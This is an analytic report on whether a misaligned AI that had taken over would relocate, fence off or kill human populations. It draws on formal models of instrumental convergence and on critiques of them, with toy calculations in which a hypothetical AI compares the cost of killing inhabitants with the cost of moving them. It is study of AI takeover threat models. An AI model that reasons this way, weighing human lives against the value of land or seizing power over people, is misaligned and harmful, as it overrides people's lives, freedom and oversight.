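# Whether a moderately misaligned AI would relocate or segregate human populations

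## The question and the terms it needs

Forced relocation by AI is a hypothetical outcome between human extinction and people being left alone, in which a powerful AI system moves people off land it wants, or fences them away from its activities, but keeps them alive. For example, an AI that no human group can overrule might want a river plain with several million inhabitants for power stations and computing centres, because the ground is flat and the river supplies cooling water. It could build around the inhabitants, move them somewhere else, or kill them. Its choice would depend on what it wants, how much of that it wants, and what the inhabitants could do in response.

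Most writing on AI risk is only about whether a misaligned AI would kill people or let them live. Relocation is mentioned in passing, usually as one way people might survive, so anyone who wants to reason about it has to borrow arguments from the debate about killing and sparing. This is not always safe, because an AI may have a good reason not to kill a farmer but no reason to leave him on his farm.

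### Terms

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals conflict with what its developers intended. An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, excludes power that the AIs acquire through payment or trade, in deals they largely honour. An AI that bought the whole plain from willing sellers would not have seized it in this sense.

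*Relocation* means moving people from their homes to another place without their free consent, so this term also excludes the willing sellers. *Segregation* means using enforced boundaries to keep people apart from AI activity or from one another. It can happen without anyone moving, for instance if the AI fences in each town on the plain. A *shelter* is an enclosed, supplied habitat that keeps people alive while the AI uses or ruins the land outside. An *upload* is a digital emulation of a person's brain. *Industrial expansion* is very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers, on Earth and then in space. It is the most likely reason an AI would want the plain.

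### Three senses of "moderate"

This report uses *moderately misaligned AI*, which is not a standard term, to mean an AI whose goals conflict with human wishes but which gives human survival some weight or limits its ambition. In ordinary speech, people might also call an AI moderate because it is not very powerful. Weight on survival, limited ambition and limited power can each occur without the others, and they lead to different behaviour on the river plain.

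Suppose an AI gives human survival some weight, wants as many resources as it can get, and faces no effective opposition. It would want the land people live on, but it would also give up some resources to keep them alive. How people live would depend on how much it was willing to give up. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motivation might keep people alive in a shelter without stopping the AI from destroying the biosphere around it. Such an AI would have a reason to move people because it cares about their survival. To leave them where they are, it would need to care a good deal more, or care about something besides survival, such as their wish to stay.

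"Some weight" is itself ambiguous. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt explains that he has in mind an AI willing to spend something like a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people, even after it learns how rich it is. One commenter describes two other structures that would also deserve the name of caring a little:

- The AI sets aside small fractions for a vast number of things, people among them, and the delay that people cause costs more than their share.
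- The AI looks at each block of resources separately and asks what it would most like to do with it. It would prefer people to exist if all else were equal, but keeping them never comes out on top.

Of these AIs, only the one Greenblatt describes can be relied on to provide the transport and the new housing. The commenter objects that even if keeping people alive takes few resources, this does not show that an AI would care in the way Greenblatt describes, and that seems right. When few resources are needed, a given amount of care is more likely to be enough, but that is no evidence about what kind of care the AI would have.

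A more basic objection is that "moderate" suggests a point on a line with full alignment at one end. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that picture. It argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice, and that a value resembling a human one can still produce a terrible result. For example, an AI that cared slightly about people getting what they want might separate them so that they could not kill one another, build them a small habitable world, or digitise their brains to save matter. The page presents these as illustrations, and its stated expectation is that events will never start down this path. Even so, the examples show that two AIs with the same small "amount" of concern could treat the same people quite differently.

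An AI's limited ambition could also spare most people, but it is a weak guarantee for anyone. Suppose an AI gives people no weight but wants only a fixed amount of computing, which this one plain can supply. Most of humanity stays where it is, because the AI has no use for the rest of the world, but the inhabitants of the plain have no protection. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might not want fast industrial expansion, perhaps because they do not care about it or dislike change, but he thinks this makes little difference to his conclusion. People could still die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing. And where several AIs share power, a few that want to expand will do so unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

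Limited power has the least to do with mildness. A weak AI would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs that people might build against it, so it might leave the plain alone for now or offer its inhabitants a bargain. It might also kill them. Greenblatt thinks a higher death toll is more likely when the AIs are less powerful, since they would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing, though he adds that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Any restraint that rests on weakness lasts only while the AI is weak.

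### Two readings of "regions they disfavour"

One natural guess is that an AI would push people into the regions it disfavours. A *disfavoured region* is a place the AI values little for its own purposes. These regions may be the places where people would least like to live, like deserts and tundra, but they need not be.

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how machines and people could end up on different land. He expected the first fully automated companies to set up in familiar industrial settings near population centres. Once they no longer needed human workers, they would move to cheaper sites, perhaps ones that people find too hot, too cold, too dry, too poisonous, too far underground or too remote. People would keep the better land. But Moravec's companies choose these sites because unwanted land is cheap, and they have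 to pay for land and obey human law. After a takeover, an AI would not have to pay the asking price and could choose land purely for its usefulness.

The land left to people then depends on how far the AI's preferences overlap with theirs. If it wants flat ground and fresh water, as in the river plain, it competes for the places where people already live, and the land it leaves is likely to be poor by human standards too. An AI that mostly wanted dry, sunny land might leave people a mild, rainy coast. People moved there might like the weather, but they would still have had no say in the move.

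### The outcomes to compare

For the inhabitants of the plain there are five main possibilities.

| Outcome | The inhabitants | The plain |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in place | They keep their homes, perhaps inside a boundary they may not cross | The AI builds around them, or builds elsewhere |
| Relocation | They live in open country somewhere else, without having agreed to go | The AI uses all of it |
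| Shelter | They live in an enclosed habitat and depend on the AI for supplies | The AI uses or ruins it, perhaps along with everything else outdoors |
| Upload | Computers run emulations of their brains | The AI uses all of it, and needs little or no land for people anywhere |
| Death | They die, by design or as a by-product | The AI uses all of it |

The boundaries of some of these terms are disputed. Greenblatt counts uploading as death only if the person did not consent and would still object on reflection. He also counts alterations that turn someone into an extremely different person against their will. By this definition, a family in a shelter is alive even if it hates living there, though Greenblatt notes that survivors could face outcomes as bad as death or worse. Estimates of how many people would die in a takeover, including his, therefore do not measure how many survivors would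 still be living at home.

The AI's reason for acting matters as well as the result. A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. An AI could have the terminal goal that people live apart from machines, and it would then move people off land even if it had no use for the land. More plausibly, the goal is instrumental, and the AI moves people because they live on land it wants to use. Displacement can also be a side effect. For example, if an AI dams a river and the fields downstream dry out, people leave even though the AI didn't plan for them to go and nobody has prepared a place for them.

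That last case needs only *indifference*, meaning that the AI gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to people or to the place they occupy. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Organised relocation requires more than indifference, because the AI has to use resources on transport, land or supplies when killing people might take fewer. It must therefore have some reason to want them alive, whether because it values them, expects to gain from them or fears the consequences of killing them.

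### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might keep people around on the machines' terms goes back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark does not specify where people would live. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued that space suits machines, so industry could shift off the planet, where there is far more energy and material to use, and leave Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space". Two years later he described how this would happen. Human voters would heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, and companies would do their riskier research off the planet. People who wanted to transform themselves beyond set human limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans, and with it the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money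 to set up a homestead in space.

In this scheme people exclude the machines, the reverse of what happens on the river plain, and the arrangement depends on people keeping the vote and the means to enforce it. Moravec did not expect it to last. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in a catalogue of predictions at Elon University, he described one way it could break down: a company fails, its research division in space carries on without supervision, and the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". By the end of the decade he was openly treating the human preserve as temporary. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that "tame" superintelligences might protect and support people for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He was content with this because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants. His scheme also shows that separation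 gives people little protection unless something stops the stronger party from crossing the boundary.

### Why it matters if nobody dies

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) gives a reason to think that something has gone badly wrong even if the AI moves everyone off the plain without a single death and houses them well. He starts from Minsky's remark and borrows an account of freedom from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition. On this account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. A party can dominate another without ever interfering, because the capacity is enough. A dog with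 a kind owner and the run of the house is still a pet, because the owner could stop being kind at any time.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. People under a power are free only if they can contest its decisions effectively, and the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow one. Some writers hope instead for an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people. Sparrow replies that people would still depend on its goodwill as long as it was able to harm them. Freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

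Sparrow writes about a friendly AI, so his argument applies with more force to a moderately misaligned one. But the argument is not specific to relocation. If the AI leaves inhabitants on the plain because it happens to prefer another site, they are as much subject to its will as those it moves. In Sparrow's terms, both groups lost their freedom when the AI gained its power.

The doctrine of negative liberty, which Sparrow rejects, does separate the two groups. Under this doctrine, a person is free as long as nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants. The people still on the plain may then have lost little so far, while those the AI has moved have lost the choice of where to live. So someone who finds Sparrow's standard too demanding still has a reason to object to relocation. Those who accept the standard can add the practical objection that people in shelters, who depend on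 the AI for air, food and water, have even less chance of contesting its next decision than they had at home.

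## What formal models say about land an AI could use

Energy, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, so AIs with quite different final goals could all want the river plain. Writers on AI risk call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Steve Omohundro described it in 2008 as a set of "basic AI drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a thesis in 2012. According to Bostrom, some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

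In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical model of the case Omohundro and Bostrom had made in prose. They did so partly to answer critics such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. The model deals with which parts of the world an agent takes resources from, so it fits the river plain well, but it must be extended to distinguish moving people from killing them.

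### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into *n* regions, and each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its current state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, machines or know-how. It allocates some of these to each region, and the actions it can take there depend on that allocation. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones.

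The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Only the final state counts, and the agent picks whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

Let the river plain be region *h*. The agent is *indifferent* to *h* if U_h is the same for every state the plain could be in. It then acts there only for the sake of other regions. A *null action* is one that yields no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region through which the agent gets back everything it puts in and, at some point, gains something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return more than they took.

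Their first theorem is weak. If an indifferent agent can take a cheap lunch in *h* without disturbing its best plan, then at least one of its best plans includes taking something from *h*. The second is stronger. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions with no resources from *h*. Suppose a cheap lunch in *h* would supply everything needed for some plan *b* in the other regions, and that

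U(b) > u.

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in *h*, meaning that an indifferent agent that can gain on balance from using the plain's resources will take some of them.

Theorem 3 extends this to agents that do care about the plain. Let Δu be the most that the plain's state can matter to the agent, meaning the difference between U_h in the best state and U_h in the worst. The conclusion still holds if

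U(b) > u + Δu.

In the proof, an agent that takes the cheap lunch and carries out *b* gets at least U(b) plus the lowest possible value of U_h. An agent that takes nothing from the plain gets at most *u* plus the highest possible value of U_h, which is less by assumption. So an agent whose utility from a region varies by at most Δu still exploits that region when doing so gains it more than Δu elsewhere.

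### A universe of six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

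Here is a small case with made-up numbers. People live in region *h*, which starts as 1 0 1. The AI's factories are in region *f*, which starts as 0 0 0. A 1 in *f* is worth 1 to the AI and a 1 in *h* is worth *w*. If the AI takes nothing from *h*, the best it can do in *f* is to burn one bit and use the energy to flip another, for a total of 1. If it burns all of *h*, it can flip all of *f* and get 3. What it actually does depends on *w*:

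| Worth of a 1 in the people's region | *h* ends as | *f* ends as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 1 + 3w |

The people's region never ends in the state it started in. If the inhabitants liked 1 0 1, an AI that cares little about their region destroys it, and an AI that cares more about their region than about its own factories "improves" it into something they did not ask for. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, an agent that pushes the world to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them.

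In this example, the plain's state can matter to the AI by at most 3*w*, so Theorem 3 guarantees that the AI takes something as long as 3 > 1 + 3*w*, or *w* < 2/3. When *w* is between 2/3 and 1, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the AI still burns the middle bit. An AI may therefore still take something from the plain even when the plain's state can matter to it by more than the gain elsewhere.

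### What the model leaves out

In the middle row of the table, the AI burns one bit of *h* and leaves the other two alone. If people live on the 1s and the 0 is waste ground, this harms nobody. A non-null action is any action that yields something, so it could be digging a mine deep under the plain or putting solar panels on a bare hillside. The theorems do not show that the agent strips the region. The agent does so in the Bit Universe because burning bits is the only source of energy there and every bit burns equally well.

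A more serious gap for studying relocation is that the model treats people as just part of the state of *h*. Only resources pass between regions, so the inhabitants cannot leave and the agent cannot move them. The model could represent killing or relocating them only as a change to *h*. The inhabitants also do not fight back or bargain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model can handle other agents only if the AI can already predict how its actions will turn out in the regions where those agents live.

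### Adding the option to move people

The extension below is this report's own illustration and does not come from any published model. It gives the AI three choices about the plain (leave the inhabitants, move them or kill them) and measures everything in the AI's own units of value:

- **G** is what the AI gains from having the land.
- **M** is what it costs to move the people and keep them alive elsewhere.
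- **D** is how much the AI minds displacing them.
- **K** is what it costs to kill them.
- **W** is how much the AI minds their deaths.

Leaving people where they are scores 0, moving them scores G − M − D, and killing them scores G − K − W. The AI moves them when M + D is less than both G and K + W.

Now suppose G = 100, M = 10 and K = 2. These figures are invented, and real costs could be very different.

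| What the AI minds | Leave | Move | Kill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 0, D = 0 | 0 | 90 | 98 | Kill |
| W = 20, D = 0 | 0 | 90 | 78 | Move |
| W = 20, D = 15 | 0 | 75 | 78 | Kill |
| W = 500, D = 120 | 0 | −30 | −402 | Leave |

The indifferent AI in the first row kills the inhabitants because killing has a slightly lower cost than relocating them. In the second row, a modest dislike of killing is enough to make the AI relocate them, since it only has to outweigh the difference of 8 between the two costs. The AI in the third row cares more about the inhabitants than the second one does, because it also dislikes uprooting them, yet it kills them. Its dislike of displacement is too weak to make it give up the land, but strong enough to cancel out its reason for relocating them rather than killing them.

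An AI would prefer moving people to killing them only if W exceeds D by more than the difference between M and K. An AI that minded displacement as much as death would never move anyone in this example. If it minded displacement a quarter as much as death, it would kill people when W is below about 11, move them when W is between 11 and 360, and leave them alone above that. This wide range is the best support the arithmetic offers for the view that a moderately misaligned AI would choose relocation, but it depends on G being ten times M and on the assumption that D rises and falls with W. W and D depend on the AI's values, which the inequality cannot determine.

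The extension also changes what Theorem 3 means for people. For an AI with W = 500 and D = 0, the best and worst states of the plain differ in value by at least 500, far more than the 100 it could gain, so Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee that it will take anything. It still takes the plain, because it can move the inhabitants out first and lose almost nothing it cares about. Δu counts the worst state of a region even when the AI can avoid it, which makes that state irrelevant to its choice.

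Two changes to G are worth trying. First, the AI might be able to build around the inhabitants and still gain 60, so moving them would have to score more than 60 instead of more than 0. An AI with D = 0 would still move them, for a score of 90, but one with D = 35 would score only 55 by moving them and would build around them.

Second, Tipler may be right that resources are plentiful elsewhere, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can use both the asteroids and the biosphere. To show that it would ignore the biosphere, one has to show that stripping it would take more resources than it yields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes the same condition about extraction in *New paper*, its announcement of the work. The reply holds for an indifferent AI. Suppose that plentiful resources in space reduce G from 100 to 8. The AI with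 W = 0 and D = 0 still kills, for a score of 6. But the AI with W = 20 and D = 0 now leaves people alone, because moving them scores −2 and killing them −14. So abundance elsewhere can protect people from an AI that minds killing them, but it does much less against one that doesn't.

An AI that wants separation for its own sake has a negative D. If D = −15 and the plain is worth nothing to the AI (G = 0), moving people scores 5 and leaving them scores 0.

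### Choosing where people go

An AI that moves people gives up the destination's value to it, V, and spends resources worth S on transporting them and keeping them alive there. An AI that cares only about survival picks the destination with the lowest V + S, which is the M in the inequality.

The AI may not send people to the land it values least, because keeping them alive there can take more resources. Suppose a frozen plateau is worth only 1 to the AI, but the resources needed to support people there, S, come to 15. A mild, rainy coast is worth 6, but people there can largely feed themselves, so S is only 4. Adding the land's value to S, the AI gives up 10 if people live on the coast and 16 if they live on the plateau, so it sends them to the coast.

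This would reverse if the AI could house and supply people anywhere for 3. The total would then be 4 for the plateau and 9 for the coast, so people would end up on the ice. Relocation would also be more attractive to the AI in general, because M would drop from 10 to 4. The guess that an AI would push people into regions it disfavours is therefore most plausible for an AI that can keep people alive with few resources in any environment and doesn't much care how they live. If it did care, it would minimise V + S + D, and D would be larger for the plateau than for the coast.

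### How much the theorems support

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that results like these give little direct support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible and unsurprising. An AI that cared as little for people as he does for the coffee beans he grinds every morning would treat people badly, but the argument about AI risk is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including ones that do care about people.

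Theorem 3 covers some of those. Thorstad distinguishes two claims about a powerful agent. The first is that it will sometimes move resources out of the human region because it sees a better use for them, as most decision-makers do at times, and often should. The second is that it will take enough to disempower humanity permanently. The second claim is much harder to show, and the theorem does not show it.

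This is a good objection to using Theorem 3 as an argument for extinction or permanent disempowerment. It has less force against relocation, since clearing one plain is a much smaller trade than disempowering everyone. But it still applies to an earlier step. To clear the plain against the inhabitants' will, an AI must first be in a position where nobody can stop it, and the theorem doesn't show that it would try to get there.

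Thorstad also points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The AI would then bring resources into that region, which he says is not obviously bad. In the six-bit example, this is the bottom row, where 1 0 1 becomes 1 1 1. A large weight stops the AI from stripping the plain, but not from rebuilding it to suit its own preferences, which could involve rehousing everyone who lives there. Thorstad would fairly answer that the theorems give no reason to expect the AI's preferences to differ from ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that they do. If we assume the AI is already misaligned, its designers' skill has little bearing on what it would do with the plain, though it does affect how likely such an AI is.

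He then lists possible fixes. Designers could give the AI a bounded utility function, make it averse to risk, or add moral constraints that it may not break for any gain. A simpler fix would have the AI estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. Applied to the figures above, this fix makes relocation more likely. If the probabilities are 1 percent for killing and 90 percent for a well-supplied relocation, the indifferent AI's score for killing drops from 98 to about 1, while its score for moving people drops only from 90 to 81. A rule against killing also makes relocation more likely. To protect people's homes as well as their lives, designers would need a separate rule against moving people without their consent.

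In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks how misaligned an AI has to be before it becomes dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. He describes two worse conditions. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering humans. He thinks nobody has shown that training will produce either condition.

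Both conditions have counterparts in the inequality, but relocation requires a smaller error than killing everyone on the plain. The AI can weight deaths properly and underweight only displacement, or it can weight both fairly well and have a G that is larger than D but smaller than W. Either case still requires some error, and the theorems cannot establish how likely that is.

### When power predicts what an AI will do

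Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects to the region model for a different reason. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's environment has separate regions and specific rules for resources, and results that depend on these assumptions can't show that a goal is useful in a wide range of situations. Tarsney instead uses decision trees and makes almost no assumptions about what the agent wants. He treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes.

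He proves that if one option gives an agent every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, extra energy, money or computing could widen the range in this way. So if an AI could take the plain without using up resources or losing other options, nearly any goal would give it a reason to do so.

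Most real choices rule out some options, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. His counterexample has four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, has an expected value of 1 under A and 5/6 under B. A "hard to please" agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, has an expected value of 1/3 under A and 1/2 under B. The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so someone who doesn't know which kind of agent is choosing can't predict its choice.

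Clearing the plain is a choice of this sort. The AI gains energy and computing, but it loses the option of keeping the settlement as it was and cannot fully restore it later. That loss would matter to an AI that wanted to study a human community in its original setting, but not to one with no interest in the settlement. We can't infer from instrumental convergence alone which of these AIs we would get.

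Tarsney thinks his results predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or trying meant giving up a great deal. This makes instrumental convergence a better guide to whether an AI would attempt a takeover than to what it would do with a particular piece of land afterwards, because an AI that already controls everything may gain very little from using one more site.

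Tarsney also considers agents that object to certain kinds of action whatever the payoff. An AI with strong enough objections to both moving and killing people would leave them alone for any G. If it objected only to moving them, it would kill them once G was larger than K + W. But someone who knows nothing about the AI's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike a kind of action than to like it, so for them D could as easily be negative as positive. Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and he does not claim that the goals of real AIs would look random.

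*Instrumental divergence* is the related point that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a preprint on how language models behave during training, reviews this and other recent criticism and concludes that it changes "the empirical burden" without removing the safety concern. That seems about right for land too. The models show that an AI with a use for inhabited land, the power to take it and little regard for the inhabitants would take it, but not how often AIs will meet those conditions.

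### AIs that want only enough

This assumes that the AI always prefers more computing. Suppose instead that it wants 40 units and has no use for more. If it can get all 40 elsewhere just as easily, then G = 0 and even an indifferent AI leaves the plain alone, because moving people and killing them both take resources. If only the plain can supply the 40 units, G is as large as before.

A bounded utility function, one of the fixes that Thorstad suggests, protects the inhabitants only if the AI stops caring about small risks before it needs their land. Every utility in Tarsney's framework lies between 0 and 1, so his agents are all bounded in one sense, yet they still tend to prefer power. An AI that has its 40 units can still want backups and defences that make it more certain of keeping them. Suppose the plain would raise its chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent. If success is worth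 1,000 in the units used above, the improvement is worth 9, and the AI with W = 20 and D = 0 leaves people alone. If success is worth 10,000, the improvement is worth 90, and the same AI moves them.

*Satisficing* is a different kind of limit. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that decision-makers with limited abilities settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing AI would accept any plan that scores above a threshold. With W = 20, D = 0 and a threshold of 50, moving people (90) and killing them (78) both pass, and the rule does not favour either. A maximiser with the same values would choose to move them.

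An AI could also stop early because searching for better plans takes effort. In a simple model from *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), an agent draws numbered balls and keeps the highest number, and each extra draw helps less than the one before. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best is 0.5 after one draw, about 0.67 after two and 0.75 after three. If each draw takes effort, the agent will soon stop. Stopping early limits how good an AI's plan is but has no direct effect on how much land the plan uses. It might also keep the AI from finding a plan as complicated as resettling several million people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems cannot show which strategies a particular limited algorithm would discover.

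Benson-Tilsen and Soares also object to satisficing itself, though only in a parenthesis and without modelling the point. One very reliable way for an AI to get a good-enough result is to build a second AI that pursues the goal without limit. Suppose the first AI wants 40 units of computing and hands the job to a maximiser. The maximiser reaches 40 and keeps expanding, onto the plain. Its values for W and D may also be lower than the first AI's, if the first AI didn't copy them. A satisficer *might* build a maximiser because that plan would pass the threshold, but many other plans would pass too, including many that need no second AI and no one's land. Whether the inhabitants are safe then depends on which acceptable plan the AI finds first, unless its designers have also limited what it may build.

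## Where an AI would compete with people, and what moving them would cost

Whether an AI would clear the river plain of people depends on what it would gain from the land and what resources it would need to keep the inhabitants alive somewhere else. Nobody can measure either for an AI that does not exist yet, but we can see what AI hardware needs today and where companies put it. Several writers have also made rough estimates for the long run.

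### What AI hardware needs today

An AI's main requirement is electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Consumption by centres that specialise in AI grew 50 percent in 2025. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, so a site also needs a lot of cooling.

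Grid connections are harder to get than land. The IEA says a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. Some American developers are building gas-fired power plants on site instead. To make these reliable, they have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

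Companies mostly build data centres near cities. Developers are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and all but two of the sites lie no more than 65 km from a city with at least 100,000 people, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). In Europe, Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, links strained grids to data centres clustering near urban areas, and notes that Amsterdam and Dublin have banned new data centres.

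A site 65 km from a city is often farmland, but a few people may live there. In October 2026, officials in Mason County, Kentucky, approved an agreement for a 2.2-gigawatt Meta data centre on roughly 2,900 acres, according to WVXU's *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky* (2026). The project will displace a historic cemetery and a mobile home park. The park has roughly two dozen residents, most of them elderly, according to WVXU's *Data center near Maysville sparks debate about land use* (2026). One resident, Lisa Helphanstine, expected her move to cost more than the $50,000 her landlord was giving her, because land for a trailer is scarce in the county. By December the residents had a January deadline to leave, according to Amman's *Residents at Meadowland Village face displacement* (2026).

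Landowners were in a stronger position than tenants. In WCPO's *Potential for $1 billion data center sparks debate in rural Mason County*, the cattle farmer Timothy Grosser says he turned down $35,000 an acre, but he feared that if his neighbours sold, "we might be an island". So the project forces out tenants, who had no say in the sale, and may surround an owner who refused to sell. The law protects Grosser's title to his land, but it would not protect him from an AI that had taken over.

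The New Indian Express' *'Struggling with water scarcity'* reports that the coastline drew Google to Visakhapatnam, an Indian port where submarine internet cables come ashore, and that the company is building on 600 acres there. A farmer there received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees and still felt that the company had shown no respect. The state government says it is providing new housing for people who lived on the site.

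People chose all these sites. Mason County's top elected official wanted jobs and tax revenue, and said the county had to move quickly because other regions were competing for the project. A livestock farmer who is suing over the zoning points out that the county already had industrial land. The sites therefore reflect what companies and officials want as well as what the hardware needs, so they aren't evidence of what an AI would prefer. An AI with its own robots could ignore jobs and taxes, but it would still need power, cooling and connections. Much of the equipment for these is near people, so an AI in a hurry might compete hardest for inhabited places at the start, when taking over a substation is quicker than building one.

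Data-centre buildings take up little land. If data centres used as much power per square kilometre as the Mason County site, those needed for all the consumption that the IEA projects for 2030 would fit into about 600 square kilometres, less than Singapore. Generating their power can take far more land. If solar farms average 10 watts per square metre over the year, the Mason County centre would need about 220 square kilometres of them to run at full load, nearly twenty times the area of the site. An AI that wanted the river plain would probably want most of it for generating power.

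### The biosphere and the Sun

In the long run, an AI that kept growing could use energy on a much larger scale. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would then take energy from both the biosphere and the Sun. He recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. This is about right for land, since burning the world's dry plant matter, very roughly a trillion tonnes, would release about as much energy as a week of sunlight on all land. The AI could use this energy to develop faster, which Soares thinks matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

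A commenter objects that plants took a long time to store this energy and the AI could burn it only once. Another replies that the AI could burn the plants and then put solar panels on the ground. That is fair, but burning the plants gains little once the AI has access to the Sun, which emits as much energy in about 50 millionths of a second as all those plants contain.

The Sun is the stronger part of Soares's case. If the AI surrounds it with energy collectors, an arrangement known as a *Dyson sphere*, Earth loses its sunlight even if the AI never touches the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates what it would cost to leave a gap for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers this fraction of the sky, where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres:

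πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore correct. He compares it to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose wealth alone would not lead him to give a stranger $77. The argument works against the people Yudkowsky is answering, who think the size of the solar system is enough to keep Earth safe. It does not show that an AI that wanted people to live would refuse to give up that fraction. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, noting that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

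A gap in the collectors might not be enough to save Earth. Another commenter points out that the collectors would give off waste heat as infrared radiation, so Earth could receive its usual sunlight plus about as much infrared. By a simple calculation, doubling the incoming energy would warm the planet by nearly 50 degrees Celsius. The AI would have to shield Earth or send the heat elsewhere. With no gap, the waste heat might keep Earth from freezing, contrary to what Soares expects, but plants would die in the dark.

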